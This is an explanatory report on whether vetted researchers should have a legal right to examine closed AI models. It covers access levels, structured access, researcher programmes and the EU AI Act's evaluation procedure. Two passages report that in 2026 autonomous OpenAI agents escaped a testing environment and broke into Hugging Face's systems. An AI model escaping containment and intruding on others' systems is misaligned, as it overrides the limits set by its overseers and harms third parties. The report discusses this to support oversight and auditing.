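# Legal Access to General-Purpose AI Models for Academic and Civil-Society Researchers

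## What access to an AI model means and who has it

A general-purpose AI model can do a wide range of tasks, from drafting a contract to reading an X-ray, and developers can build it into many products. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. Companies that make the most capable models, called frontier models, mostly keep them on their own computers and let outsiders send in questions and read the answers. Some laws now give public authorities more access. Under Article 92 of the EU AI Act, for example, the European Commission can evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do it. The dispute is over whether academic and civil-society researchers should also have a legal right to examine these models if a public authority has checked and approved the researchers.

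A right of "access" to an AI model could mean several things. *Model Access should be a Key Concern in AI Governance* (Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson, 2024) distinguishes kinds of access by which part of the model is available, what a person may do with that part, and which group the person belongs to. For example, a company may let everyone query a model, let a few testers retrain it, and let nobody outside the company see its training data.

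### How companies offer a closed model

A model's weights are the numbers that training produces and that determine how the model turns an input into an output. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model and alter it. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a Google-funded report from the British defence think tank RUSI, calls a model open if anyone can download its weights and closed if people can reach it only through an interface that a company controls.

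The two common interfaces are chat products and APIs. In a chat product such as ChatGPT, the company adds standing instructions, safety filters and a screen to type into, so someone who tests it tests the whole package and cannot easily tell which part produced an answer. An API lets a researcher's own program send queries to the model. Bucknall and Trager (2023), in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, point out that an API lets researchers automate their questions and may let them adjust settings such as how much randomness goes into the model's choice of words. The company keeps the weights in both cases.

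### One question at each level of access

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model gives worse medical advice to Black patients than to white patients with the same symptoms. What she can find out depends on how much of the model she can examine. The usual names for these levels of access come from software testing, and *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) sets them out for AI.

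A researcher with black-box access can only send inputs to a model and read its outputs. For *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested OpenAI's consumer health product in this way, through its web page. They wrote 60 patient cases, varied each in 16 ways (including the patient's race and sex), and collected 960 answers. The answers revealed a serious general fault. In 33 of 64 answers about clear emergencies, the product advised seeing a doctor within a day or two when the patient should have gone to an emergency department. The test did not settle whether race affected the advice. The advice was not urgent enough for 17.0% of Black patients and 14.3% of white patients, but the data were consistent with anything from a gap of about 8 percentage points in Black patients' favour to one of about 14 points against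 them. The researchers could not change the model's settings. They suggest that the product may contain safeguards against bias that the underlying model lacks, which is hard to check through a chat window.

An API that returns only text is still black-box access, but it makes larger and better-controlled experiments practical. In *Demographic prompt cues shift clinical recommendations in multimodal large language models*, Saravi, Winkler and colleagues (2026) sent 705 dental X-rays to three commercial models under 12 descriptions of the patient, for a total of 25,380 automated calls. They set the randomness to zero, logged the exact version of each model, and found small, systematic differences. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave Black patients a slightly worse prognosis than white patients with the same X-ray, by about a twentieth of one step on a five-step scale, and Gemini 2.5 Flash recommended slightly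 more invasive treatment for Black patients. Because the team did not check which recommendations were clinically right, they report sensitivity to race rather than bias. They also found that GPT-5.4's answers shifted when the form included fields for race and sex, even though both were marked "Not stated". Researchers with only this kind of access can observe such a shift but have little means of explaining it.

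Black-box studies can be very large. In one described in Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025), researchers gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases, each with 32 versions of the patient, and collected more than 1.7 million outputs. Some models recommended CT or MRI scans more often for patients described as having a high income. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum an audit needs, because it yields direct evidence about the system being audited. But Casper and colleagues argue that testers find only what their chosen inputs bring out, and that there are far too many possible inputs to test them all.

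Grey-box access adds some internal information, usually probabilities. A language model writes one word or word fragment at a time, computing how likely each candidate is to come next. Suppose it must answer C (see a doctor within 48 hours) or D (go to the emergency department), and it gives C a probability of 30% for a white patient and 36% for a Black patient with identical symptoms. A researcher who sees only randomly drawn answers would need nearly a thousand for each patient to have an 80% chance of detecting the gap with the usual statistical test. With the randomness set to zero, as Saravi and colleagues had it, both patients would get D every time, so the researcher could not see the gap. A researcher who can see the probabilities needs only two queries to measure it. The gain is smaller for models that write out their reasoning first, because the final probabilities depend on that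 reasoning. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, make the general point that probabilities allow more accurate estimates than repeated sampling.

Researchers can also use that written reasoning as evidence when a company shows it. In *Evaluating the Potential of Reasoning Large Language Models*, Docking, Li and colleagues (2026) asked two models to write 36,000 patient cases covering 18 diseases and compared the patients' race with US disease statistics. For the typical disease, the share of Black patients was too high by 44 percentage points in the cases from OpenAI's o3-mini and by 31 points in those from the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1. The team read a sample of 20 reasoning texts from DeepSeek-R1 and found that the model explained its choice of a patient's race with phrases such as "more prevalent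 in" and cited no figures.

Reasoning texts do not always show what drove an answer, though. White-box access lets a researcher inspect the model's weights and intermediate computations, and change them to see what happens. *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?* (Ahsan and Wallace, 2025) studied two small Gemma models, whose weights Google lets anyone download. It used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a model's internal activity into thousands of separate features, to find the feature that best predicted a patient's race from hospital discharge notes. Only 4.3% of the notes mentioned race. This feature responded to the words "African American", but also to cocaine use, gunshot wounds and incarceration.

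They then turned that feature up while each model processed summaries of 500 hospital stays, and asked it whether each patient was at risk of becoming belligerent. The share of "yes" answers rose by 51 percentage points in the smaller model and 80 points in the larger. Turning up the matching feature for white patients had little effect. None of the models' explanations mentioned race. The size of the increase is weak evidence of how the models behave in everyday use, because the researchers amplified the feature artificially and chose the strength with a score that rewarded "yes" answers in fluent text. Still, the experiment revealed a link between race and supposed danger that a reader of the models' explanations would have missed. Repeating it on GPT-5.4 or Claude would require help from the company that developed the model.

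Full access to a model's internals doesn't reveal how the model was developed or how people use it. Casper and colleagues use the term "outside-the-box" access for access to this additional information, which includes training data, documentation, deployment details and the company's own test results. The researcher could search the training data for the source of a gap in medical advice, and check the internal test results to see whether the company had already found the gap. One scientist interviewed by Bucknall and Trager said that worrying behaviour is hard to interpret without the training data, because the model may be copying something in that data or generalising in a new way. Bucknall and Trager also cite an author who attributed a model's behaviour to a training method and learned after publication that the company had not used that method on the model.

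Usage logs, the records of what people ask a model and what it answers, would also let researchers study real conversations. Ramaswamy and colleagues concede that their invented cases are cleaner than real conversations, in which patients leave out symptoms and misapply advice. Many logs would not show the patient's race, however, and few would show what happened to the patient afterwards. Mozilla's *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (2024) recommends collecting usage information from volunteers, without relying on the companies.

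Papers draw the borders between these levels differently. Casper and colleagues count fine-tuning (training a model further on one's own examples) as white-box access, while Charnock and colleagues count a basic form of it as grey-box. Charnock and colleagues list a model's raw reasoning text under black-box access, while Hurel and colleagues list it under grey-box. Hurel and colleagues also include training data in white-box access, though most others do not. A company and a researcher can therefore agree on "grey-box access" but disagree about what the company must provide.

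### Structured access

A person can look inside a model without holding a copy of it. In *Structured Access*, Shevlane (2022) gave that name to arrangements in which people interact with an AI system under controls set by the developer, without receiving the system itself. He wanted to prevent misuse by keeping dangerous capabilities from spreading, while still allowing safe uses. By this definition, an ordinary commercial API is a form of structured access.

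Bucknall and Trager applied this idea to research by proposing a "research API" for sufficiently trusted researchers. It would show probabilities, allow fine-tuning, disclose more about how the company built the model, and keep old versions running so that others can repeat experiments. Casper and colleagues go further with "de facto white-box" access, which lets researchers run any analysis on the model's internals through an interface but not copy the weights. This would, in principle, make the Gemma experiment possible on a closed model.

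### A right, a safe harbor and a voluntary programme

How deep a researcher's access goes is a separate question from who decides whether she gets it. Debates about researcher access often conflate three legal ideas that would leave her in quite different positions.

Under a right of access, a researcher applies and a public authority checks whether she meets criteria set in law. If the authority approves her, the company has a duty to provide what the law specifies, whether or not it likes her project. Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act already works roughly like this for data that the largest online platforms hold.

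A safe harbor protects a researcher from penalties for research she can already carry out. To test whether a chatbot's safety filters treat patients differently, she might have to send prompts that the terms of service forbid, and the company could then close her account or take her to court. *AI System Access for Researchers and Other Third Parties*, from NTIA, a US government agency for telecommunications policy, lists claims over copyright, breach of contract and circumvention of terms of service among the risks researchers face, and notes that several commenters proposed a safe harbor. With one in place, she could run her black-box tests without fear of those penalties, provided she acted in good faith and kept to its conditions. It would not entitle her to probabilities, weights or training data.

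In a voluntary programme, the company decides whom to admit, what to show them and when to stop. OpenAI, for instance, has offered researchers subsidised use of its API. A company can also include a promise not to sue, which would make the programme a voluntary safe harbor. But applicants the company rejects have no one to appeal to unless it has let someone else choose whom to admit. Mozilla recommends something similar, a programme with an independent intermediary.

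A right to see a model's probabilities would not by itself protect a researcher who breaks the terms of service in a different test, so a law might need to provide both access and legal protection.

### Who can look today

- The public can use chat products and APIs under the companies' terms of service, and can download open models.
- Members of company research programmes get extras such as cheaper API use or a look at a model before release, because the company has accepted them.
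- Contracted evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research test models by agreement with the developer. Charnock and colleagues report that they often get black-box access only, and for days rather than weeks.
- Government bodies in Britain and the United States test models by agreement with developers; the UK's AI Security Institute assessed 30 between 2023 and 2025, according to Hurel and colleagues. The European Commission, acting through its AI Office, can demand access under the AI Act.

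Academics mostly fall into the first two groups, and this was already affecting their work in 2023. Bucknall and Trager reviewed 66 papers on AI safety and found that 26 of the 37 from company laboratories relied on internal access to the model under study, compared with one of the 18 from universities.

The Commission is the only one on this list that can compel a company to open a closed model. The three main positions differ over who else, if anyone, should have that power. Supporters of a statutory right want researchers vetted by a public authority to be able to require access to a company's models, under conditions set by law. Others would reserve compulsory access for governments and the experts they appoint or license. A third camp wants the law to protect good-faith researchers from lawsuits and account bans, but to let each company decide how much access to give.

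## The case for a legal right of access for vetted researchers

Researchers who want more access to a closed model than ordinary customers have usually need to ask the company that made it. Esme Harrington and Mathias Vermeulen surveyed how six companies handled such requests in a 2024 study for Mozilla: OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Cohere, Midjourney and Inflection. Four of them offered approved researchers cheaper use of their APIs, but it was unclear how they chose among applicants. None shared information about how people used its models, and the leading companies kept their training data closed. Midjourney cancelled, without refunds, several accounts belonging to researchers who were testing whether its image generator would reproduce copyrighted material. Researcher access programmes have lasted. *After the Award* (2026) cites September 2026 versions of the web pages for OpenAI's Researcher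 Access Program and Anthropic's External Researcher Access Program.

Harrington and Vermeulen object that a company that decides which projects get access can favour those that suit its own priorities or threaten it least. Supporters of a legal right want to take that decision away from the company, and they make four main arguments. Much of the evidence comes from social media, where researchers have argued with companies about access for longer than they have with AI companies.

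### Findings a company would not welcome

1. A company often learns of its product's harms before anyone else does, and it may lose money if the public finds out.
2. Researchers whom the company selects are less likely to look for those harms and publish them. A government that wants its AI industry to prosper has a similar reason to select cautiously.
3. A legal right would admit researchers whom neither the company nor the government selects.
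4. A legal right would therefore bring out harms that would otherwise stay hidden.

Companies in other industries have held back bad news. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) recalls that asbestos companies were among the first to notice what asbestos did to workers' lungs, and that Exxon had accurate forecasts of global warming in the late 1970s, but neither the asbestos companies nor Exxon disclosed what they knew. More recently, four Meta employees gave the US Congress documents to support their allegation that the company had hidden research on risks to children from its apps and virtual-reality devices. Meta replied that any deletions would have protected the privacy of minors.

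When companies choose which researchers to work with, they can distort the evidence even if every researcher is honest. Drug companies once funded and promoted only those heart researchers whose methods tended to show that drugs for irregular heartbeat were safe and effective, and many of these researchers became prominent in the field. Bak-Coleman and colleagues see a similar danger in Meta's joint project with academics on the 2020 US election. The two academic leads already had ties to Meta, they could recruit only people who had worked on an earlier Meta project, and Meta had to approve every experimental design. It later emerged that Meta had taken 63 temporary measures against harmful content around the time of the study, which the researchers had not disclosed when they published. The project's independent observer called the arrangement "independence by permission". Some companies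 still prefer such arrangements. *Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Pierri, Araujo and colleagues, 2025) describes meetings with platforms at which one suggestion was that researchers state their hypotheses and let the platforms test them.

In 2026, autonomous OpenAI agents escaped a testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Three researchers carried out the only outside investigation, which the evaluation group METR published. They had six days at OpenAI's offices and seven questions agreed in advance, and they could not query the main model involved. OpenAI could redact any non-public information from their report, according to Goyal, Cen and Ho in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026).

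The complaint about governments rests on less evidence. In *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, Hatheway (2026) discusses a plan for a working group of officials and industry executives to design the official vetting of new models. She argues that a review is not independent if the companies under review help design it.

The most doubtful premise is that no interested party would select the researchers. Under a legal right, a public authority vets them, so the government selects them at least in part. Supporters can reply that the authority would check only qualifications and safeguards, and let researchers choose their topics. They can also propose that an independent body help with the vetting. CDT Europe's *Submission to European Commission Delegated Act on DSA Article 40 Data Access* (2023), a civil-liberties group's advice on platform data, recommends an independent advisory body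 with its own legal personality and annual budget, and lists "corporate capture or government overreach" among the dangers. Such a body would weaken the government's influence over who gets access, though the government would still write the criteria.

### More people than a public authority can hire

1. People use general-purpose models in so many fields that no single institution could examine all the effects.
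2. Public authorities have too few specialists to do more than a small part of the work.
3. Universities and civil-society groups have people who could do much of the rest if they had access.
4. A legal right would therefore get many more of the effects examined.

Testing AI models takes many kinds of knowledge. For its Red Teaming Network, a group of outsiders who try to make its models fail or behave harmfully, OpenAI sought people from more than two dozen fields, including child safety, finance, chemistry and linguistics. Harrington and Vermeulen conclude that governments should not leave outside research to any one organisation, such as an AI safety institute, because that organisation would become a bottleneck.

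It is less clear that universities and charities have enough qualified people. Hatheway, who wants more independent testing, writes that nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector and that most researchers able to evaluate frontier systems work for the companies that build them. A right of access would not create more such researchers, and it would take up officials' time because somebody has to vet the applicants. Harrington and Vermeulen expect qualified people to be so scarce that an existing specialised body would probably have to do the vetting.

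The argument is stronger for knowledge of other subjects than for skill in analysing a model's internals. An emergency doctor can judge a chatbot's advice to patients without a doctorate in machine learning. But a doctor who only wants to do that can often use an ordinary account, and so has less need for a legal right of access.

### Results that others can repeat

1. Scientists should rely on an important result only after people with no stake in it have repeated the work.
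2. Companies that sell closed models produce much of the evidence about those models' safety.
3. Outsiders cannot repeat that work without access that the companies control.
4. A legal right would therefore let science check what it now has to take on trust.

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) argues that outsiders find it nearly impossible to verify an AI company's safety claims, because the company can observe how people use its model and where the model fails, and outsiders mostly cannot. The paper contrasts this with medicines, cars and aircraft, which have independent testing and compulsory disclosure. However, the comparison is a better argument for strong regulators than for a right of access for researchers. Drug companies, as Hatheway says, run their clinical trials under a framework that the US Food and Drug Administration established, and it is this government agency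 that demands the evidence.

Bak-Coleman and colleagues give an example of why it matters who analyzes the data. Researchers often call a result significant if its p-value, the probability of a difference at least that large when there is no real effect, is below 5%. Meta's staff used a looser threshold of 10% in a study of the company's benefits for well-being. In the joint election project, the researchers tested many outcomes, so they applied a stricter correction. They found that votes for Donald Trump fell by 2.6% among people who withdrew from the platform. The p-value was 1.5% before the correction and 7.6% after it, so they reported no significant effect. Under the well-being study's threshold, the same result would have counted as significant. Either choice is defensible, and an outsider with the data could show readers how much the conclusion depends on it.

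AI models pose an additional difficulty because a company can change a model or the filters around it at any time. Harrington and Vermeulen found that most of the companies in their survey did not make versions stable or clear enough for others to reproduce a study. The image generators Dall-E, from OpenAI, and Gemini, from Google, contained a filter that added words to users' prompts to make the people in the pictures more diverse. A researcher who did not know about the filter could easily have attributed its effects to the model.

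Whether outsiders need a legal right of access to reproduce a result depends on the kind of result. If a company publishes its test questions and keeps the tested version of the model available, anyone with an API account can repeat a black-box test. A legal right would matter more for results that depend on a model's internals, its training data or records of its use.

Access may also fail to provide trustworthy evidence. Academics in Social Science One, an earlier data-sharing programme with Meta, waited almost two years for the data. They had written several papers before they learned that the data left out nearly half of the users whose political preferences were known. Bak-Coleman and colleagues find no sign that Meta did this on purpose, but the academics had no independent way to check what Meta had sent them.

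An experiment by Goyal and colleagues suggests that deeper access helps with this problem. They trained 1,500 small classifiers, programs that sort inputs into two groups, and simulated a developer who sometimes gave the auditor a classifier's answer to a different input. An auditor who could see the classifiers' inner layers was much better at catching the substitution, probably because many layers of internal activity are harder to fake than a single answer. The classifiers were far simpler than commercial language models like ChatGPT, so the result is only suggestive for those models.

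### Questions that security agencies leave aside

1. Official testing concentrates on threats to national security.
2. Models may also discriminate, harm people's mental health or mislead them about public affairs.
3. Academic and civil-society researchers want to study these effects and need access to do so.
4. A legal right would therefore fill a gap that official testing leaves.

Hatheway's main example is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's testing body, which works largely on risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. One option for the White House plan in May 2026 would have put intelligence and cybersecurity officials in charge of reviewing new models. Hatheway wants independent institutes to also cover privacy and the quality of information.

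Companies' choices leave gaps too. Harrington and Vermeulen report that Inflection picked biological engineering for its outside testing, and that OpenAI acknowledged its selection of GPT-4 testers was biased towards English-speaking academics in the United States, Canada and Britain. Terms of service can also exclude whole subjects. *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (2026) observes that some organisations have begun to try AI in job and police interviews, while the terms of some models stop academics from testing those uses. A better list of priorities would not entirely solve this, because selecting researchers by priority area may miss contributions that nobody foresaw (*Beyond Release*, 2025).

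Some official testing is broader. The 2023 agreements between companies and Britain's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) covered effects on society as well as misuse.

The need for special access is more doubtful for these questions. Several teams have already tested whether a patient's race affects a model's medical advice, without any legal right of access. NTIA accepts that inputs and outputs may be enough to investigate unlawful discrimination. Goyal and colleagues used 1,650 small classifiers to test how well an auditor could estimate the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups. More queries and a larger auditing program improved the estimate, but access to the model's internals added little.

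The case for a right is stronger in mental health research. To learn whether a chatbot harms people in distress, researchers would want to see weeks of their conversations with it, which the company holds. These records are also some of the most private data the company has. Harrington and Vermeulen point out that social media researchers often work with posts that users made public, while chatbot users expect their conversations to stay private. A law that opened such records to researchers would need to require users' consent or very strong safeguards.

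### Who asks for compulsion

Many people who make these arguments do not call for a law that compels companies to open their models. The clearest call comes from *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025), which answers the companies' objection about secrecy with a trial that Anthropic ran with Britain's institute and OpenMined, a non-profit that builds privacy software. The model and the institute's test questions went into a secure enclave, a sealed computing environment that ran only code both sides had approved. This design hides the weights from the institute and the questions from the company. The test took less than two hours once everything was in place.

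Beers and Toner conclude that companies can no longer treat privacy, security and intellectual property as conclusive reasons to refuse access. But in OpenMined's projects so far, the system's owner could turn down any research question. They therefore want legislation as a "backstop" to make companies comply with important research they would rather decline. Their example is the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, a proposed US law under which the National Science Foundation would vet projects and social media companies would have to supply internal information. The trial shows only that the method works on a small scale. It used GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, and Beers and Toner say the largest models would need significant engineering work.

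Pierri and colleagues would use an existing law to compel access. They argue that services such as ChatGPT already meet the criteria of the EU's Digital Services Act, whose Article 40 gives vetted researchers a right to data. *Puppets or partners?* (2026) also demands compulsory access for researchers, but to data from large online platforms, not to AI models. Bak-Coleman and colleagues write more cautiously that regulation may be necessary, and they call the Digital Services Act a step in the right direction.

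Harrington and Vermeulen want compulsion if voluntary methods fail. They make eight recommendations, seven of them to companies:

- subsidise API access for researchers
- give researchers a fast way to appeal against account suspensions
- promise not to pursue researchers who act in good faith
- keep model versions stable and label them clearly
- offer deeper access through a structured programme
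- help researchers collect usage data from volunteers
- publish regular transparency reports

The eighth proposal, for policymakers, is an independent body that would choose research projects, hand out subsidised API access, and authorise access to models, data and internal documents. It could start as a voluntary scheme run by an existing public body or an industry-funded organisation. One version, a review board that Stanford researchers proposed in 2022, would only make recommendations and leave the final decision to the developer. Harrington and Vermeulen add that a legal mandate may be necessary, because companies had been reluctant to let even Britain's institute test models before release. The mandate would cover authorised outside researchers as well as the institutes.

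In its 2024 discussion, NTIA reports calls for mandatory access but does not endorse them. One group of commenters asked the government to mandate access to companies' technical infrastructure. Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models recommended "mandated" researcher access but made it subject to the provider's consent, which seems to let companies refuse. NTIA notes that EU law treats researcher access as indispensable in some cases. Because of the risks to security and privacy, NTIA advises vetting researchers, monitoring what they do and limiting what they can access.

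Kembery and colleagues want better evidence before any law. They propose that evaluators first measure how each kind of access changes what people can make a model do, and that companies publish policies on who gets access and why. After 18 months or more, they say, governments should consider regulation, such as a duty to follow best practice. Such a duty would govern how companies make decisions, but individual researchers could not use it to demand access. One of their arguments nevertheless favours moving quickly. If today's models are fairly safe and later ones are not, now may be the best time for safety research, and companies that keep researchers out would waste it.

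Others ask for better voluntary arrangements. *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* proposes a standard "Research Use" addendum to companies' terms, which would permit genuine research on sensitive subjects under ethical oversight. Hatheway describes a network of well-funded institutes with "proper access" but does not say what would oblige a company to provide it.

### What an access clause would have to settle

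A legislature that accepted the case for a right of access would still have to write a rule that covers what researchers need, for example, to test whether a model gives Black patients worse medical advice than white patients.

A researcher would first have to qualify for access. Under EU law, this depends mainly on affiliation with a research organisation that works on a non-profit basis or in the public interest. Harrington and Vermeulen warn that this kind of definition may exclude people at organisations that also campaign, which are more likely to study effects on society. A clause could instead base approval on the researcher's competence, independence from the company, funding and plans for protecting the data. It should also allow approval for continuous monitoring, because some faults appear only when a company updates its model.

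Someone then has to decide on her application. A regulator has legal authority but may be a poor judge of science, while a research funder such as the National Science Foundation knows how to judge proposals but has no power over AI companies. The two could share the job, with an independent panel assessing the project and the regulator issuing a binding order. Harrington and Vermeulen discuss another proposal, which would let several organisations approve researchers in their own networks and answer for any misuse. That would be quicker and would reduce the influence of any one body, but the organisations might apply very different standards.

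A sensible rule would give a researcher the least sensitive access that can answer her question. She might start with a fixed version of the model and the probabilities it assigns to possible answers, and ask to see its internals only if she needed to explain a gap she had found. The law would have to list these items by name, because "grey-box" and "white-box" mean different things to different people. It should also require companies to publish a catalogue of what they hold because, as *Puppets or partners?* points out, researchers who have been refused broad access may not know enough to specify the data they need. And it should guarantee that researchers test the same model the public uses, since a company could otherwise supply a slightly different one through a research interface.

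In return for access, the researcher would take on security duties. For black-box tests these could be light, such as reporting a dangerous flaw to the company before publishing it. For access to model internals or usage records, the clause could require her to work in a secure environment that logs her actions and lets her take out only results. Harrington and Vermeulen describe one such method, in which a researcher writes her code against a mock system with mock data and the company then runs it on the real one. The clause should ensure that the company checks the code only for security and privacy, because otherwise it could veto her research question.

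The researcher's right to publish needs equally firm wording. A company can fairly ask to see a draft and object, within a fixed number of days, to the release of trade secrets or security details. It should not be able to block a conclusion, and someone other than the company should settle disputes over redactions. Without these limits, contract terms can undo the right. Bak-Coleman and colleagues report that X told some researchers to delete all the data they had collected or pay $42,000 a month. The clause should also protect her from account bans and lawsuits over the approved work, as AI researchers asked companies to do in a 2024 open letter.

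Both the researcher and the company would need a right of appeal. The researcher should be able to challenge a rejection by the authority or a delay by the company, since a delay can end a project just as a refusal can. According to *Puppets or partners?*, platforms are already delaying or refusing requests for public data under the Digital Services Act. Deadlines and fines would help. The company should be able to object to an order, but only on narrow grounds. For non-public data, the Digital Services Act accepts two: that the company does not have the data, or that access would seriously endanger security or confidential information.

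### Who would pay

Critics can object that a right without money would serve only rich universities. Pierri and colleagues, who support the right to platform data, write that researchers often need access to data before they can win a grant, but need a grant to pay for the time and legal help that applying for data requires. People early in their careers and at poorer institutions suffer most. Universities also have small legal teams to deal with the companies' large, well-funded ones.

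AI research also involves computing costs. Harrington and Vermeulen found that thorough testing through a commercial API can be expensive enough to shut some researchers out. The fairness experiment by Goyal and colleagues strengthens the objection, because the auditor gained more from extra queries and computing than from deeper access to the model. A law that granted access to model internals but provided no funding would have given that auditor the less useful resource.

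Deeper access can sometimes save money, however. A researcher who can see a model's probabilities may need far fewer queries than one who sees only its answers. Goyal and colleagues argue that access, data and computing can partly replace one another, so a regulator could ask a company that withholds internals to provide more queries instead. This would not work for every question; in their test with substituted answers, the auditor could not make up for a lack of access this way.

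The simplest remedy would be to require companies to process a reasonable number of queries free of charge for each approved project. Public bodies could also allocate computing resources. The National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, a US pilot programme, has done so with donations from industry, including $20 million in computing credits from Microsoft and $1.25 million in model credits from OpenAI. But donors can attach conditions: Anthropic gave credits to the same pilot, but not for research on model safety. A compulsory levy distributed by an independent body would avoid that problem. Hatheway suggests redirecting existing technology subsidies and adding money from philanthropy.

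Free queries would not cover a researcher's salary or a lawyer's fee for reading the company's terms. The law could provide small grants for preparing applications and a single standard contract, so that each university does not have to negotiate its own. To break the circle that Pierri and colleagues describe, the authority could also approve a project on condition that the researcher finds funding, so that the researcher can show the approval to funders.

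## The case for limiting access to government and the experts it appoints or licenses

Under EU law, only the European Commission can compel a company to provide access to a general-purpose AI model. A bill in the US Congress would require the largest developers to give government-licensed private assessors access to their systems. Neither gives researchers their own right of access. People who defend these limits can still agree that companies should not choose their own critics.

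### Why keep the list short

The best argument for reserving this power to public authorities is that they can act on what they find. Suppose a biologist with deep access to a model discovers that it will help an amateur make a virus more dangerous. She can warn the company, which may ignore her, or publish, which may help the amateur. The European Commission, by contrast, can keep a model off the market in an urgent case before formal proceedings begin, under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which governs how it evaluates models and takes action against their developers.

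The law can also oblige officials to keep secrets. Article 339 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union forbids them from disclosing professional secrets even after they leave their jobs, and the 2026 regulation extends this duty to the experts the Commission appoints. Academics, by contrast, advance their careers by publishing. Public authorities are also accountable in ways that academics are not. A company that thinks the Commission has gone too far can challenge it in court, and legislators can question the officials responsible.

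Access is easier to secure when fewer people have it. Suppose, as an invented example, that each person with access had a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking something serious in a given year, independently of the others. A group of 60 would have about a 6% chance of at least one leak that year, and a group of 1,000 would have about a 63% chance. Researchers who can study a model without copying it pose less of a risk than people who hold its weights, but an authority that wants very deep access still has reason to keep the group small.

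Governments employ few of the specialists needed to assess AI models. Licensing lets the state set the conditions while private organisations supply the staff. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a US think tank, argues that licensing assessors also means Congress does not have to write detailed technical standards into law, so methods can change as models do.

Some of these arguments are weaker than they seem. A regulation imposes secrecy duties on the Commission's outside experts, some of whom may be academics. A law could impose the same duties on researchers who apply on their own initiative. The argument from accountability has a similar weakness, because under a researcher right a public authority would approve each applicant and the courts could review its decisions.

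Researchers will never have officials' power to act, but officials can act on other people's findings as well as their own, and sometimes they have nothing else to go on. Brando Benifei, who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned from a company blog post that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face (Gao, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, in the Chinese business outlet Yicai). The arguments for a short list therefore support giving the deepest access to few people, but they don't rule out giving shallower access to many more.

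### The European procedure

The AI Act's duties for developers of general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026.

1. The scientific panel raises an alert. The panel consists of 60 independent experts whom the European Commission recruited under Article 68 of the Act. According to the European Commission's *Article 90*, it may alert the AI Office if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk, or that the model meets the Act's conditions for a "systemic risk" model, a class with extra duties. At least a simple majority of the panel must agree, under Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025), a copy of the panel's rules. The alert must give facts and reasons. It may include information that the panel gathered on its own initiative, according to the text of the Act on ai-act-law.eu.

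2. The AI Office asks the company for documents and information under Article 91. Before it requests access to the model itself, it may also hold a "structured dialogue" with the company about its internal testing and safeguards.

3. The AI Office decides whether to evaluate the model. The European Commission's *Article 92*, which shows the Act as it stood on 27 July 2026, requires it to consult the AI Board first, a body of representatives from the member states. It may then check whether the company is meeting its obligations, provided that the information it already has is insufficient. Or it may investigate systemic risks, typically after an alert from the panel, although it can start without one.

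4. The Commission decides who will do the work. It may appoint independent experts, from the panel or from elsewhere, to carry out the evaluation on its behalf.

5. The Commission requests access through an API or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The request must state its legal basis, purpose and reasons, set a deadline, and mention the fines for refusing.

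6. The Commission may fine a company that fails to provide access. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, gives the maximum as 3% of global turnover or €15 million. The higher figure applies, so a company with a turnover of €10 billion would risk €300 million.

The Commission has discretion throughout. Under *Article 90* of the Act, as reproduced by RGPD, the Commission decides after an alert whether to use its powers. The panel cannot demand access by itself, and a member who loses the vote cannot issue an alert.

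### How deep the Commission can look, and which experts it can send

Article 92 left open what "technical means" included and how the Commission would judge whether an expert was independent. The Commission published a draft regulation on both points in March 2026. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI developers see how EU Commission could access their models*, reported that the draft would cover a model's weights and the infrastructure it runs on. The Commission adopted the regulation on 20 July, and Future of Life Institute's *Conduct of Evaluations and Proceedings* (2026) gives 10 August as the date it entered into force. The final text gives companies at least 21 days to answer the Commission's preliminary findings, up from at least 14 in the draft.

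The Commission may ask for about the deepest access possible, including source code, weights, the hosting infrastructure, and the ability to inspect and modify the system's state while using the model. It may also for every level of access that the company's own employees have. The company must not impose technical limits that materially impede the evaluation, and the Commission can make it switch off any logging that would record the tests. This access goes well beyond the research API that Bucknall and Trager proposed for academics. The only general limit is that the access must suit the objectives of the evaluation.

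The experts must meet three criteria, which activeMind.legal's *Article 68* reproduces: relevant expertise, independence from any provider of AI systems or general-purpose models, and the ability to work diligently, accurately and objectively. To judge independence, the Commission must consider:

- whether the expert shares ownership, governance, management, personnel or resources with a provider
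- whether the Commission has appointed the expert as an evaluator before
- whether the expert has had a contract with the company under evaluation, or with any other provider, over at least the previous 12 months

Each expert must also declare any interests and remain independent throughout the appointment. A consulting contract with Google six months ago would count against an applicant but would not automatically exclude her. During their term, panel members may not work for a provider or have a contract with one that could affect their independence, according to Springlex's *Article 10 Independence, impartiality and objectivity* (2025).

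The Commission can find experts through an open call, keep a standing list of those it has approved, appoint panel members directly, or run a procurement procedure. The company can object to an expert and give its reasons, but the Commission makes the decision. It may end the appointment if the objection "manifestly and unequivocally" proves that the expert does not qualify.

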